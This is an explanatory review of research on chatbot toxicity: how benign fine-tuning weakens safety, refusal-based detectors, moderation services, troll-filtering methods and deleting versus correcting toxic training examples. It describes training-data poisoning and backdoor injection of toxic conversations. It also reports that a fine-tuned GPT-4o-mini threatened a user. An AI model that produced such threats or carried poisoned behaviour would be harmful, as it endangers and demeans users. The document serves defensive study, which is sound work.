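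Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The models may forget their safety training, in which case their toxicity should return to its level before instruction tuning. Or they may pick up the style of the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should end up with similar toxicity rates. The results fit neither explanation perfectly. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B came close to their original levels, but Gemma-2B ended almost four percentage points above its own. The six models did become more alike, with rates that ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. A single pass over one dataset isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

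The researchers also tested popular models that members of the public had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, compared with 1.1% for the original. A version of Llama-2 that its creator had "uncensored" reached 10%, but a Gemma-2-2B model with a similar purpose stayed at 0.8%. On the most toxic prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 adapted for Chinese was more toxic than the original, and one adapted for German was less toxic. None of the uploaders had published a safety evaluation, so someone who downloaded one of these models could not tell whether it had become more or less toxic without testing it.

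These models are at least two years old, and none has more than eight billion weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper, found a similar effect in GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. After training on Dolly, the model threatened to kill the user for voting and mocked the user's body. The original model had done neither. The trained model still refused many harmful requests, so a developer who counted only refusals could have missed the change.

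### Why harmless training weakens safety

Most research on this problem measures compliance with dangerous requests, which differs from toxicity but may share some of its causes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened safety alignment, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

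Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same difference in newer models. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.5% of a set of malicious instructions. Fine-tuning raised this to 14.5% with 20 passes over a dataset of mathematics problems, 45% with 20 passes over a programming dataset, and 95.5% with just five passes over 100 harmful examples. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also became less safe after training on mathematics or code.

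Compliance rose steadily with the number of passes. Hawkins and colleagues had trained for only one pass because earlier work suggested that the number made little difference to safety. If toxicity behaves like compliance, their figures could understate how toxic a chatbot becomes when its developer trains it for more passes.

Larger models are affected too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a single pass of fine-tuning on Dolly made Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights substantially more harmful. All three models came out in 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models.

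Researchers disagree about why training on data unrelated to safety can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's weights. They found that the gradients that preserve safety lie along relatively few directions, and that the gradients for learning a new task often point partly against them. Each step of learning mathematics, for example, can therefore push the model a little further from safe behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the first training steps may barely affect safety, but that the curvature of the training objective gradually bends the model's path into directions that do.

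Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a fine-tuned model still represents what is unsafe about a request, but that fine-tuning damages the pathway from that representation to a refusal. They reject conflicting gradients as the main cause of lost refusals. They saw the damage after only 100 harmless examples. A damaged pathway would also explain their finding that a few safety examples are enough to restore refusals, which would be surprising if the model had forgotten what harm is. They also found that low-rank adapters reduce the early damage but protect less as fine-tuning increases.

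*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made a model less safe. The researchers chose examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their effect on its weights. A toxicity detector would do little to keep such examples out because harmless examples can pass through these filters, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

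It is unclear how much of this applies to the chatbots in *Optimus*. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute the toxic replies of their clean chatbots to the base models, but they do not report LLaMA-2-Chat's RTR before fine-tuning, so some of its toxicity could have come from the harmless training. The results of Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the toxicity was inherited, since Llama-2 was the only model that did not become more toxic after training on Dolly. But Cheruvu and colleagues trained it for three passes instead of one, and on small talk instead of instructions. Running the original LLaMA-2-Chat on the same test contexts would show how much of the toxicity was there before fine-tuning.

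## Detecting toxic examples in the training data

A developer with tens of thousands of conversations and no reviewers needs a program, called a detector, to pick out the toxic ones. Toxic examples that the detector misses lower its recall and stay in the training data, where they can still make the chatbot toxic. Harmless examples that it flags by mistake lower its precision, and the developer then loses or alters conversations that the chatbot could have learned from.

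Cheruvu and colleagues detect toxic examples with a language model that another company has already trained to avoid harmful conversations. The developer does not know what kind of toxicity to expect, so the researchers do not train a detector on labelled examples.

### The refusal classifier

A safety-aligned model usually responds to an abusive or dangerous message with a refusal, such as an apology and a statement that it can't help. The refusal classifier uses this tendency to test for toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues show the model one training example, with the context and reply formatted as a conversation between two users. They describe this format in the prompt and instruct the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is safe to write the next turn.

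They do not let the model write its answer, because language models choose words partly at random and the same example could get a "yes" one time and a "no" the next. They read the log-likelihoods of the two answers instead. A log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the two values, the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

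P(no) = e^ℓ_no / (e^ℓ_yes + e^ℓ_no).

The classifier flags the example as toxic if P(no) is above 0.5.

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, the shop's reply is an insult, and the model gives log-likelihoods of −1.2 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no". These correspond to probabilities of 0.30 and 0.67. The remaining 0.03 belongs to other words, which the softmax leaves out. P(no) is therefore 0.67 / (0.30 + 0.67), or about 0.69, and the classifier flags the reply.

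With two possible answers, a threshold of 0.5 flags every example for which "no" is more likely than "yes". Lowering the threshold would catch more toxic examples but also flag more harmless ones. A developer can't measure this trade-off without labelled examples, so 0.5 is a reasonable default. This defence gives the whole reply a single score, whereas some others score each token.

The developer asks the model about the whole conversation, although the chatbot learns only the reply. If one person makes a racist remark and the other politely objects, the model may answer "no" because of the remark. The developer would then flag a reply that the chatbot should learn. Such examples are common in some datasets. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, chatbots gave safe replies to about two thirds of offensive messages.

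### Comparison with two moderation services

Cheruvu and colleagues tested the method on 24,000 examples for the offensive category and 4,400 for the specialised one. Half of each set was toxic, and the harmless half came from PersonaChat. They tried seven language models from four families, as well as OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity.

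Language models can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so the researchers used ChatGPT to write ten versions of the prompt. The table shows averages over the ten versions for the language models and results from a single run for the services.

| Detector | Offensive: precision | Offensive: recall | Offensive: F1 | Specialised: precision | Specialised: recall | Specialised: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
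| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 97.1% | 81.9% | 88.8% | 96.7% | 83.2% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 97.7% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 97.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 92.4% | 72.9% | 79.6% | 91.6% | 68.1% | 76.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87.4% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 86.6% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| Vicuna 33B | 95.0% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 94.0% | 32.9% | 40.5% |
| OPT-IML 30B | 53.6% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 54.5% | 75.0% | 62.9% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 66.1% | 37.8% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
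| OpenAI moderation | 99.2% | 55.3% | 71.0% | 99.3% | 64.4% | 78.1% |
| Perspective | 99.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 99.8% | 55.9% | 71.6% |

The two services were almost always right when they flagged an example, but they missed a large share of the toxic ones. Of 12,000 toxic examples in the offensive category, OpenAI's service missed about 5,400 and LLaMA-2-Chat 13B missed about 1,700. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 60 of the 12,000 harmless examples, and the LLaMA model wrongly flagged about 250.

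In the specialised category, the services' recall depended heavily on the kind of toxicity. OpenAI's service detected 84% of the biased opinions, 70% of the replies that agreed with a toxic remark, and 37% of those that ignored a risk to the user. Perspective detected 84% of the agreeing replies but only 51% of the biased opinions and 20% of the replies that ignored a risk. Perspective was built to evaluate single comments, so it probably detected the agreeing replies because the remark they agreed with contained offensive words. Replies that ignore a risk usually contain no offensive words.

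The comparison is a little unfair to the services because it used a strict setting for them. Cheruvu and colleagues counted an example as toxic if Perspective scored it at least 0.5. For OpenAI's service, they used its yes-or-no flag because they found that it did not supply probabilities at the time. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) found that the same flag missed too many toxic prompts, and used the service's numerical scores for each type of harm instead. The services flagged fewer than 0.5% of the harmless examples, while the two smaller LLaMA models flagged between 2% and 3%. With a lower threshold, the services would have found more of the toxic examples but raised more false alarms. A fairer test would set every detector to flag the same share of harmless examples and then compare recall.

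### Model family, size and wording

LLaMA-2-Chat was the only safety-aligned family among the four, and its 7B and 13B versions detected toxic examples far better than the other models. Vicuna came next. Its developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have learned some of ChatGPT's caution. OPT-IML, which had instruction tuning but no safety alignment, flagged 72% of the toxic examples in the offensive category and 63% of the harmless ones, which is not much better than guessing. FLAN-T5 did badly even though its instruction tuning had included detecting toxic language.

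These results fit the idea that the method depends on safety alignment, but the model families also differ in architecture and training data. Hu and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea. They built a related detector on a range of models and found that it worked better on those that were harder to jailbreak, or trick into bypassing their safety training with specially written prompts.

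Larger models were not better detectors, for reasons that are unclear. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B found fewer toxic examples than the 7B and 13B versions and flagged more harmless ones, and Vicuna 33B had much lower recall than Vicuna 13B.

The 70B model was also much more sensitive to the prompt's wording. In the offensive category, the standard deviation of its recall across the ten prompts was 19 percentage points, compared with eight for the 13B model and five for the 7B. With a prompt one standard deviation worse than average, the 70B model would find 54% of the toxic examples, slightly fewer than OpenAI's service, while the 7B and 13B models would still find more than 75%. This matters to developers without labelled data, because they can't tell which prompts work well.

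For their later experiments, Cheruvu and colleagues picked the model with the highest F1 in each category, which was the 13B for offensive examples and the 7B for specialised ones. A developer without labels couldn't choose this way either, but the choice made little difference because the two models' F1 scores were within 2.4 points of each other in both categories.

### Why the test may have been too easy

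The harmless examples were all small talk from PersonaChat, while the toxic ones came mostly from Reddit and from people trying to provoke chatbots. A detector could do well on this test by learning to tell arguments from small talk, without recognising which replies in an argument are toxic.

The datasets that supplied the toxic examples also contain harmless replies, many of them to hostile or distressed messages. Cheruvu and colleagues used some of these harmless replies to train and check their evaluators, the classifiers that measure how toxic a finished chatbot is, but not to test the detectors.

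The evaluators' results suggest that this matters. The offensive evaluator had trained on the same kind of toxicity it had to recognise, yet it found only 60% of the toxic examples in its validation set and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the harmless ones. The refusal classifier, which had no training for the task, found 86% of toxic examples and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Part of the difference may be due to size, because the evaluator is a version of BERT, which is much smaller than a 13-billion-weight model. The evaluator's validation set also included harmless replies from the toxic datasets, which are harder to tell apart from toxic ones.

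The equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples also make precision look better than it would be in most real datasets. Let q be the share of the dataset that is toxic, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then

precision = q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × f).

If 100 of a developer's 10,000 examples were toxic, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B would flag about 86 of them and 203 of the harmless ones, so its precision would be 30% instead of 98%. The precision of OpenAI's service would fall to about 54%. If 1,000 of the examples were toxic, precision would be 82% for the LLaMA model and 93% for OpenAI's service.

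A precision of 30% would do little harm here, because the developer would be flagging only 2% of the harmless conversations and could delete them without losing much. The harm would be greater if the mistakes fell mostly on one subject, such as illness or religion, because the chatbot would then have few examples of how to discuss it. The PersonaChat conversations are small talk, so they can't show whether this happens.

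### Detectors that need labelled examples

Supervised detectors tend to do well on the kind of toxicity they were trained on and much worse on other kinds. Cheruvu and colleagues tested a 2023 detector built by prefix tuning, which trains a short series of vectors added to a language model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They chose the version that had transferred best to new datasets in its creators' tests. Its F1 was 48.9% on the offensive examples and 60.2% on the specialised ones, well below both moderation services.

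Hu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Like the refusal classifier, their detector uses a safety-aligned model's tendency to refuse, but it learns how to interpret that tendency from labelled examples. It classifies users' prompts rather than the chatbot's replies.

The researchers first had LLaMA-2 answer each of 200 prompts 100 times and counted how often it refused. It refused toxic prompts much more often than harmless ones, even when it answered most of the time. The share of refusals separated the two kinds of prompt with 80.5% accuracy. The researchers then tried a measure that needed much less computation: the score the model gave to "Sorry" as the first word of its answer, before it had written anything. This was about as accurate, at 81%.

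The finished detector, called MULI, uses the scores of all the tokens that could begin the answer, of which there are tens of thousands. It turns each token's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and rescales the result to a common range. It then adds up the rescaled values z₁ to zₙ, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

A higher score means the prompt is more likely to be toxic. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled prompts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. Words that often begin a refusal, such as "Cannot" and "Unable", were especially useful.

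The title describes this detection as "free" because a company that already runs a model to answer its users gets the scores with almost no extra computation. The advantage disappears for someone filtering a training set, because they have to run the model on every example just to get the scores.

MULI needs few labeled prompts. Trained on nine harmless prompts and one toxic prompt, it found 61% of the toxic prompts in a test set while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. With about 5,000 training prompts, it found 81%. It was less accurate when the training and test prompts came from different sources. On one test set, with false alarms limited to 0.1%, recall was 66.9% after training on prompts from the same source and 31.3% after training on prompts from another. Recall fell by more than half, though Hu and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A developer would face a similar mismatch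 between training data and real conversations if an attacker chose an unusual kind of toxicity.

They also found that Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2 as a detector, so a newer model is not necessarily a better choice. Compressing LLaMA-2 7B to save memory reduced its detector's recall from 82% to 63%, with false alarms limited to 1%. A small developer with one graphics card might well use a compressed model, and would need to check whether compression also lowers the refusal classifier's recall.

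Hu and colleagues did not test MULI on complete exchanges. A developer could give it a context and reply as one prompt, but it might then flag both the toxic message and the polite objection, as the refusal classifier may do.

### Results on real users' messages

Hu and colleagues tested MULI on ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots. The harmless prompts came from the same collections as the toxic ones, which makes the test harder and more realistic than one that uses PersonaChat. In ToxicChat, 7% of the prompts were toxic, and a quarter of the toxic ones were attempts to jailbreak the chatbot. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the researchers themselves labelled a selection of prompts, and about 26% of those in the test set were toxic.

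They compared MULI with OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a language model fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe). The table shows each detector's recall when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% or 0.1% of the harmless prompts.

| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | ToxicChat, 0.1% false alarms | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% false alarms | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% false alarms |
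|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.3% | 67.5% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 39.0% | 6.1% | 81.6% | 63.7% |

MULI had an advantage over the other two detectors because it was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test. But their low recall isn't only due to a strict threshold, since both missed at least half of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

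OpenAI's service did much better on LMSYS-Chat-1M than on ToxicChat, apparently because the toxicity in LMSYS-Chat-1M was more obvious. It scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. A developer who tested the service on just one collection would badly misjudge its performance on the other.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether each prompt was toxic. Without any labelled examples, it found 71.8% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. That was well above what Llama Guard and the moderation service found at a similar false-alarm rate, but below MULI's 86.7%. The result supports the general idea behind the refusal classifier, that a capable language model can detect toxicity without special training.

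"Toxic" has a broader meaning in these collections than it does for the chatbots in this field. A request for a fictional drug dealer's recipe counted as toxic, although it insults no one. Some of MULI's mistakes were also arguable. The harmless prompts it rated most toxic included a request for "something risque", and the toxic prompt it rated safest was a question about what the chatbot thought of a "terrible person" who sat next to the user.

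### The services in 2026

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so developers who don't already use Perspective cannot start now. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

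The closure also affects research. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat it as a lesson about the measurement infrastructure that studies of language and evaluations of language models depend on. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective results in *Optimus* or run the same detector on a new dataset for comparison.

OpenAI still runs its moderation service but has replaced the text-only model that Cheruvu and colleagues used in the *Optimus* comparison. The new model, introduced in September 2024, is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate than the previous model, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports better accuracy across forty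 languages and says that the service is free within usage limits.

The notes for developers also describe an attempt to reduce bias. A detector can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hatred, and then flag harmless messages that mention the group. OpenAI filled the gap in template sentences with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

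These are the company's own claims. The F1 scores of 71.0% and 78.1% in *Optimus* are for the older model, and the current one may do better, particularly on replies that are toxic only in context. The figures for Llama Guard are also from 2024 and are weak evidence about guard models released since. A developer choosing a detector in 2026 should therefore test the current versions on a few hundred labelled examples of their own, including harmless replies to hostile messages. Neither *Optimus* nor Hu and colleagues measured how often detectors flag such replies.

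### Looking at who wrote the example

When one person has contributed several examples, a developer can use the others to help judge a doubtful one. Ju and colleagues used this approach to distinguish "helpers", who contribute in good faith, from "trolls", who don't.

The SafetyMix benchmark addresses a slightly different problem from toxicity injection. Each contributor supplies messages and labels them as safe or unsafe, and the goal is to train a safety classifier on this data. Some contributors are trolls, who do their damage mainly through false labels. The messages came from crowdworkers, and the researchers simulated the trolls by changing the labels. To make the task difficult, they limited each training set to 200 messages, about ten per contributor. Half of the contributors were trolls.

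All of their main methods start by checking each contributor's labels against a classifier that was not trained on them. They split the training data into several parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this until every message has a prediction. A disagreement between the prediction and the contributor's label is a sign of trolling.

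The simplest method removes every message where the two disagree. Another counts each contributor's disagreements and removes all messages from anyone above a certain limit. A combined method removes the worst contributors entirely, then removes any suspicious messages from the rest.

A further method, Soft PURR, gives each message a trust score that blends the message itself with the contributor's record:

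score = α × f + (1 − α) × g.

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the contributor's label, g is the average of f over the same person's other messages, and α sets the balance between f and g. Suppose a contributor labels a message safe and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.4. With α at 0.5, the message scores 0.65 if the person's other messages average 0.9, and 0.35 if they average 0.3. If the limit is 0.5, the developer keeps the message when it comes from the more reliable contributor and removes it when it comes from the other.

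The table shows the error rate of the final safety classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove all the bad data.

| Contributors mixed with helpers | What they do | No removal | Suspicious messages removed | Contributors and messages removed | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All contributors label correctly | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
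| Standard trolls | Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | Do the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Label 80% of their messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Write only unsafe messages that are hard to classify, and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

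Using the contributor's record helped most against people who labelled everything safe or everything unsafe. Against lazy trolls, the combined method did no better than removing single messages. Removing whole contributors without also checking their remaining messages worked less well, with an error rate of 23% for standard trolls. Those trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, so removing all their messages discards good data. Soft PURR did almost as well as the combined method against standard, master and lazy trolls, but much worse against those who labelled everything the same way.

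The combined method found 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, while the method that looks only at single messages found 68%. The combined method's precision was 54%, so almost half of the examples it removed were fine. The final classifier still improved, because bad labels did more harm than the loss of some good ones.

### When the contributor's record does not help

With gaslight trolls, every method that removed data made the classifier worse. Removing whole contributors raised the error rate from 21% to 38%, even though it removed 63% of the trolls' messages and none of the helpers'. The reason is unclear, but Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of the hard, unsafe messages these trolls write.

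This failure matters because gaslight trolls are the trolls that most resemble an attacker who injects toxicity into a chatbot's training data. A developer who trains on unlabelled user messages treats them all as safe, so the attacker only has to write toxic messages.

The developer can avoid part of the problem by using a detector that did not learn from the contaminated data. Ju and colleagues did this in a second experiment on 527 messages from 81 conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the messages with an existing safety classifier and applied Soft PURR to the scores. Including the user's other messages gave a better combination of precision and recall than judging each message alone.

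The sample was small, and the crowdworkers were looking for poor messages of any kind, including off-topic or nonsensical ones. The experiment therefore shows that people who write one poor message tend to write others, but it doesn't directly show that the method finds toxicity.

A developer could identify toxic contributors more reliably by counting how many of each person's messages an ordinary detector flags. Cheruvu and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on offensive examples and measured a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. As a rough calculation, if the detector's mistakes were independent of one another, removing everyone with two or more flagged messages out of ten would catch more than 99% of the people who wrote ten toxic messages and remove about one in 1,000 ordinary users.

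Real mistakes are not independent. If the detector misses someone's style of writing once, it will probably miss it again, and it may repeatedly flag an ordinary user who often talks about abuse or illness. The true benefit would therefore be smaller, but a weak detector could still become considerably more useful. The same idea would work with the refusal classifier, by averaging P(no) over everything a person has written. Cheruvu and colleagues score each example separately.

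It also depends on knowing who wrote each message. A company that retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations usually has account names, and a forum scraper can keep them, but a dataset downloaded from a public repository may not include them. An attacker can also open a new account for each conversation, which leaves no history to examine. Backdoor attacks would be harder to spot too. In the attacks that Weeks and colleagues simulated, the fake users were toxic in only 40% of their turns, so their average score would look much less suspicious than that of someone who was abusive throughout.

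## Deleting flagged examples or replacing them

Once a detector has flagged the toxic examples, the developer can delete them and fine-tune the chatbot on the rest, or keep each example's context and replace the reply. Cheruvu and colleagues compared these two approaches.

### The case for deletion

Deletion needs nothing beyond the detector. It works with any model and any training method, and it puts no machine-written text into the data. It rests on four assumptions:

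- The detector finds most of the toxic examples.
- The harm shrinks roughly in line with their number.
- A chatbot with no toxic examples to copy will answer a hostile message acceptably.
- The developer can afford to lose the harmless examples that the detector flags by mistake.

The specialised category, in which replies agree with toxic remarks, express bias or ignore a risk to the user, is a good test of these assumptions. Its training set has 22,000 examples, of which 2,200 are toxic. The detector was the refusal classifier based on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, which had found 83.2% of the toxic examples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates,

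toxic examples missed = 2,200 × (1 − 0.832) ≈ 370

harmless examples deleted = 19,800 × 0.0283 ≈ 560.

About 19,600 examples remain, and 1.9% of them are toxic, down from 10%. The detector has worked fairly well, and the developer has lost less than 3% of the harmless conversations.

Deleting flagged examples removed 83% of the toxic examples but lowered the LLaMA-2 chatbot's response toxicity rate (RTR) on toxic contexts only from 59.6% to 44.1%. A chatbot trained on clean data had an RTR of 13.1%, so deletion removed only a third of the toxicity that the toxic examples had added.

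The table shows the RTR after deletion with each of the three detectors that Cheruvu and colleagues tried.

| Chatbot and category | No defence | Refusal classifier | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, offensive | 14.2% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| BART, offensive | 22.8% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-2, offensive | 50.8% | 28.2% | 29.0% | 38.0% | 8.8% |
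| BlenderBot, specialised | 69.9% | 42.6% | 52.5% | 60.2% | 13.1% |
| BART, specialised | 79.8% | 52.1% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-2, specialised | 59.6% | 44.1% | 51.7% | 53.0% | 13.1% |

Deleting flagged examples always reduced toxicity, but never to the level of a chatbot trained on clean data. BlenderBot came closest in the offensive category, where it had learned the least toxicity to begin with.

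A detector with higher recall does not always lead to a less toxic chatbot. Perspective found fewer of the toxic examples than OpenAI's service in both categories, yet deleting the examples Perspective flagged left a less toxic chatbot in all six rows. In the specialised category, this is probably because Perspective was better at finding replies that agree with a toxic remark, the most common type in the dataset. The offensive category has no breakdown by reply type, so the reason there is unclear.

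### Why a few hundred examples do so much damage

The harmless examples were all small talk, so almost every hostile, biased or distressed message in the training data came with a toxic reply. Deleting a flagged example removes both the message and the reply, so it does not change this pattern. After deletion, the chatbot trains on about 370 such messages instead of 2,200, but every one still has a toxic reply, so the training data contains no good examples of how to answer them.

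This explanation is an inference from the make-up of the data, and Cheruvu and colleagues did not test it separately. It fits the simulations by Weeks and colleagues, in which most of the damage on toxic contexts came at low injection rates. It also suggests that deletion might work better on data from a real forum, where some people answer hostile messages decently. Those replies would give the chatbot something better to imitate, unless the detector flagged them too, as the refusal classifier might.

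It is also doubtful that a chatbot trained without toxic examples will behave acceptably. The LLaMA-2 chatbot still had a result of about 13.1% in the specialised category when trained on clean data, so even a perfect detector could not bring it lower. PersonaChat contains hardly any hostile messages, so a chatbot trained on it responds to them as its base model would have. To do better, it needs examples of good replies to such messages.

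### Keeping the context and changing the reply

To replace a flagged example, the developer keeps its context and substitutes a corrected reply for the toxic one. Fine-tuning teaches the chatbot to produce only the reply, so it learns how to respond to a hostile message without learning to write one.

Cheruvu and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. Canned correction uses the same reply every time, which begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and then thanks the user for sharing and talking. Contextual correction uses a safety-aligned model, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, to write a new reply for each context. The researchers prompted the model to join a conversation between two users as "a prosocial person", to avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and to answer the last message with empathy and without judging. They gave it the context but not the toxic reply.

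Suppose a user complains that a new colleague is slow and adds that people from small villages are all a bit dim. In the original data, the other person agrees. The table shows what each method would do with this invented example.

| Version | Reply that the chatbot learns |
|---|---|
| Original | "Ha, they really are." |
| Deleted | None, because the user's complaint is gone as well |
| Canned | "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for sharing |
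| Contextual | "That sounds frustrating. Most people are slow in a new job, though, wherever they grew up. Could you show him how you do it?" |

Both corrections teach the chatbot not to agree with a remark like this. The contextual one also shows it how to disagree while still helping with the user's problem.

In the specialised training set, replacement gives a corrected reply to about 1,830 of the 2,200 contexts that had a toxic one. The detector misses the other 370 or so, which leaves toxic replies after 17% of these contexts. Deletion would leave the same 370 toxic replies, but they would follow every such context still in the set.

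### Results after training on the corrected data

The results here come from ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected data, before the preference training that completes the Optimus defence.

Replacement almost eliminated toxic replies from the two smaller chatbots. In the offensive category, BART and BlenderBot had an RTR of 0% or 0.2% with every detector and both kinds of correction. In the specialised category, ten of their twelve results were 2% or lower. The other two, both with Perspective and contextual correction, were 2.7% for BlenderBot and 6.4% for BART. Every RTR was lower than when the same chatbot was trained on clean data, so the corrected replies must have taught the chatbots something that clean small talk had not.

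LLaMA-2 was harder to protect (see the next table). Its RTR with clean data was 8.8% in the offensive category and 13.1% in the specialised one.

| Detector and category | Deletion | Canned correction | Contextual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal classifier, offensive | 28.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Perspective, offensive | 29.0% | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI moderation, offensive | 38.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% |
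| Refusal classifier, specialised | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| Perspective, specialised | 51.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI moderation, specialised | 53.0% | 14.4% | 19.5% |

Within each row, the detector and the toxic examples it missed are the same. With the refusal classifier, the chatbot trained on about 370 toxic specialised examples whether the developer deleted or replaced the rest. Its RTR was 44.1% after deletion and 7.6% after contextual correction. This is strong evidence that the corrected replies themselves reduce toxicity.

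But they did not make up for a poor detector. In the specialised category, neither moderation service brought LLaMA-2's toxicity down to the level reached with clean data. Cheruvu and colleagues traced the problem to the types of toxicity each service tended to miss. The table compares the share of each type the service found with the chatbot's RTR on contexts of that type.

| Service | Type of toxicity | Found by the service | RTR, canned | RTR, contextual |
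|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Biased opinion | 84% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | Agreeing with a toxic remark | 70% | 16.6% | 19.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Ignoring risk | 37% | 21.5% | 34.3% |
| Perspective | Agreeing with a toxic remark | 84% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | Biased opinion | 51% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Perspective | Ignoring risk | 20% | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The fewer examples of a type either service found, the more toxic the chatbot was on that type. LLaMA-2 evidently learned different habits for different kinds of message, so correcting one kind of toxicity did not fully correct another. Someone who relied on Perspective could end up with a chatbot that rarely agrees with bigots but still gives toxic replies to almost a third of contexts that call for attention to a risk.

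BART and BlenderBot showed less of this weakness. They may have learned a cruder rule, such as giving the corrected type of reply to anything that doesn't look like small talk. LLaMA-2 is far larger and may learn finer distinctions, but its different training method could also explain the difference.

### Canned and contextual correction compared

Canned correction left LLaMA-2 less toxic than contextual correction did in all six comparisons. The gap was about one percentage point with the refusal classifier in the specialised category, but 20 points with OpenAI's service in the offensive category.

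Cheruvu and colleagues describe the difference between canned and contextual correction as not significant. They report an average RTR of 1.22% for canned correction and 1.86% for contextual correction, but only across the cases that beat the clean baseline, which leaves out the cases where contextual correction did worst. The two averages also appear to cover different cases, because 1.22% matches the average over canned correction's 16 successes and 1.86% matches the average over contextual correction's 14. Across all 18 combinations of chatbot, category and detector, the average is 2.6% for canned correction and 5.8% for contextual correction. For LLaMA-2 alone, the averages are 7.5% and 15.6%.

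One possible explanation is that a single sentence repeated thousands of times is much easier to learn than thousands of different replies. The comparison also isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers retrained the evaluators for contextual correction but used the original ones for canned correction.

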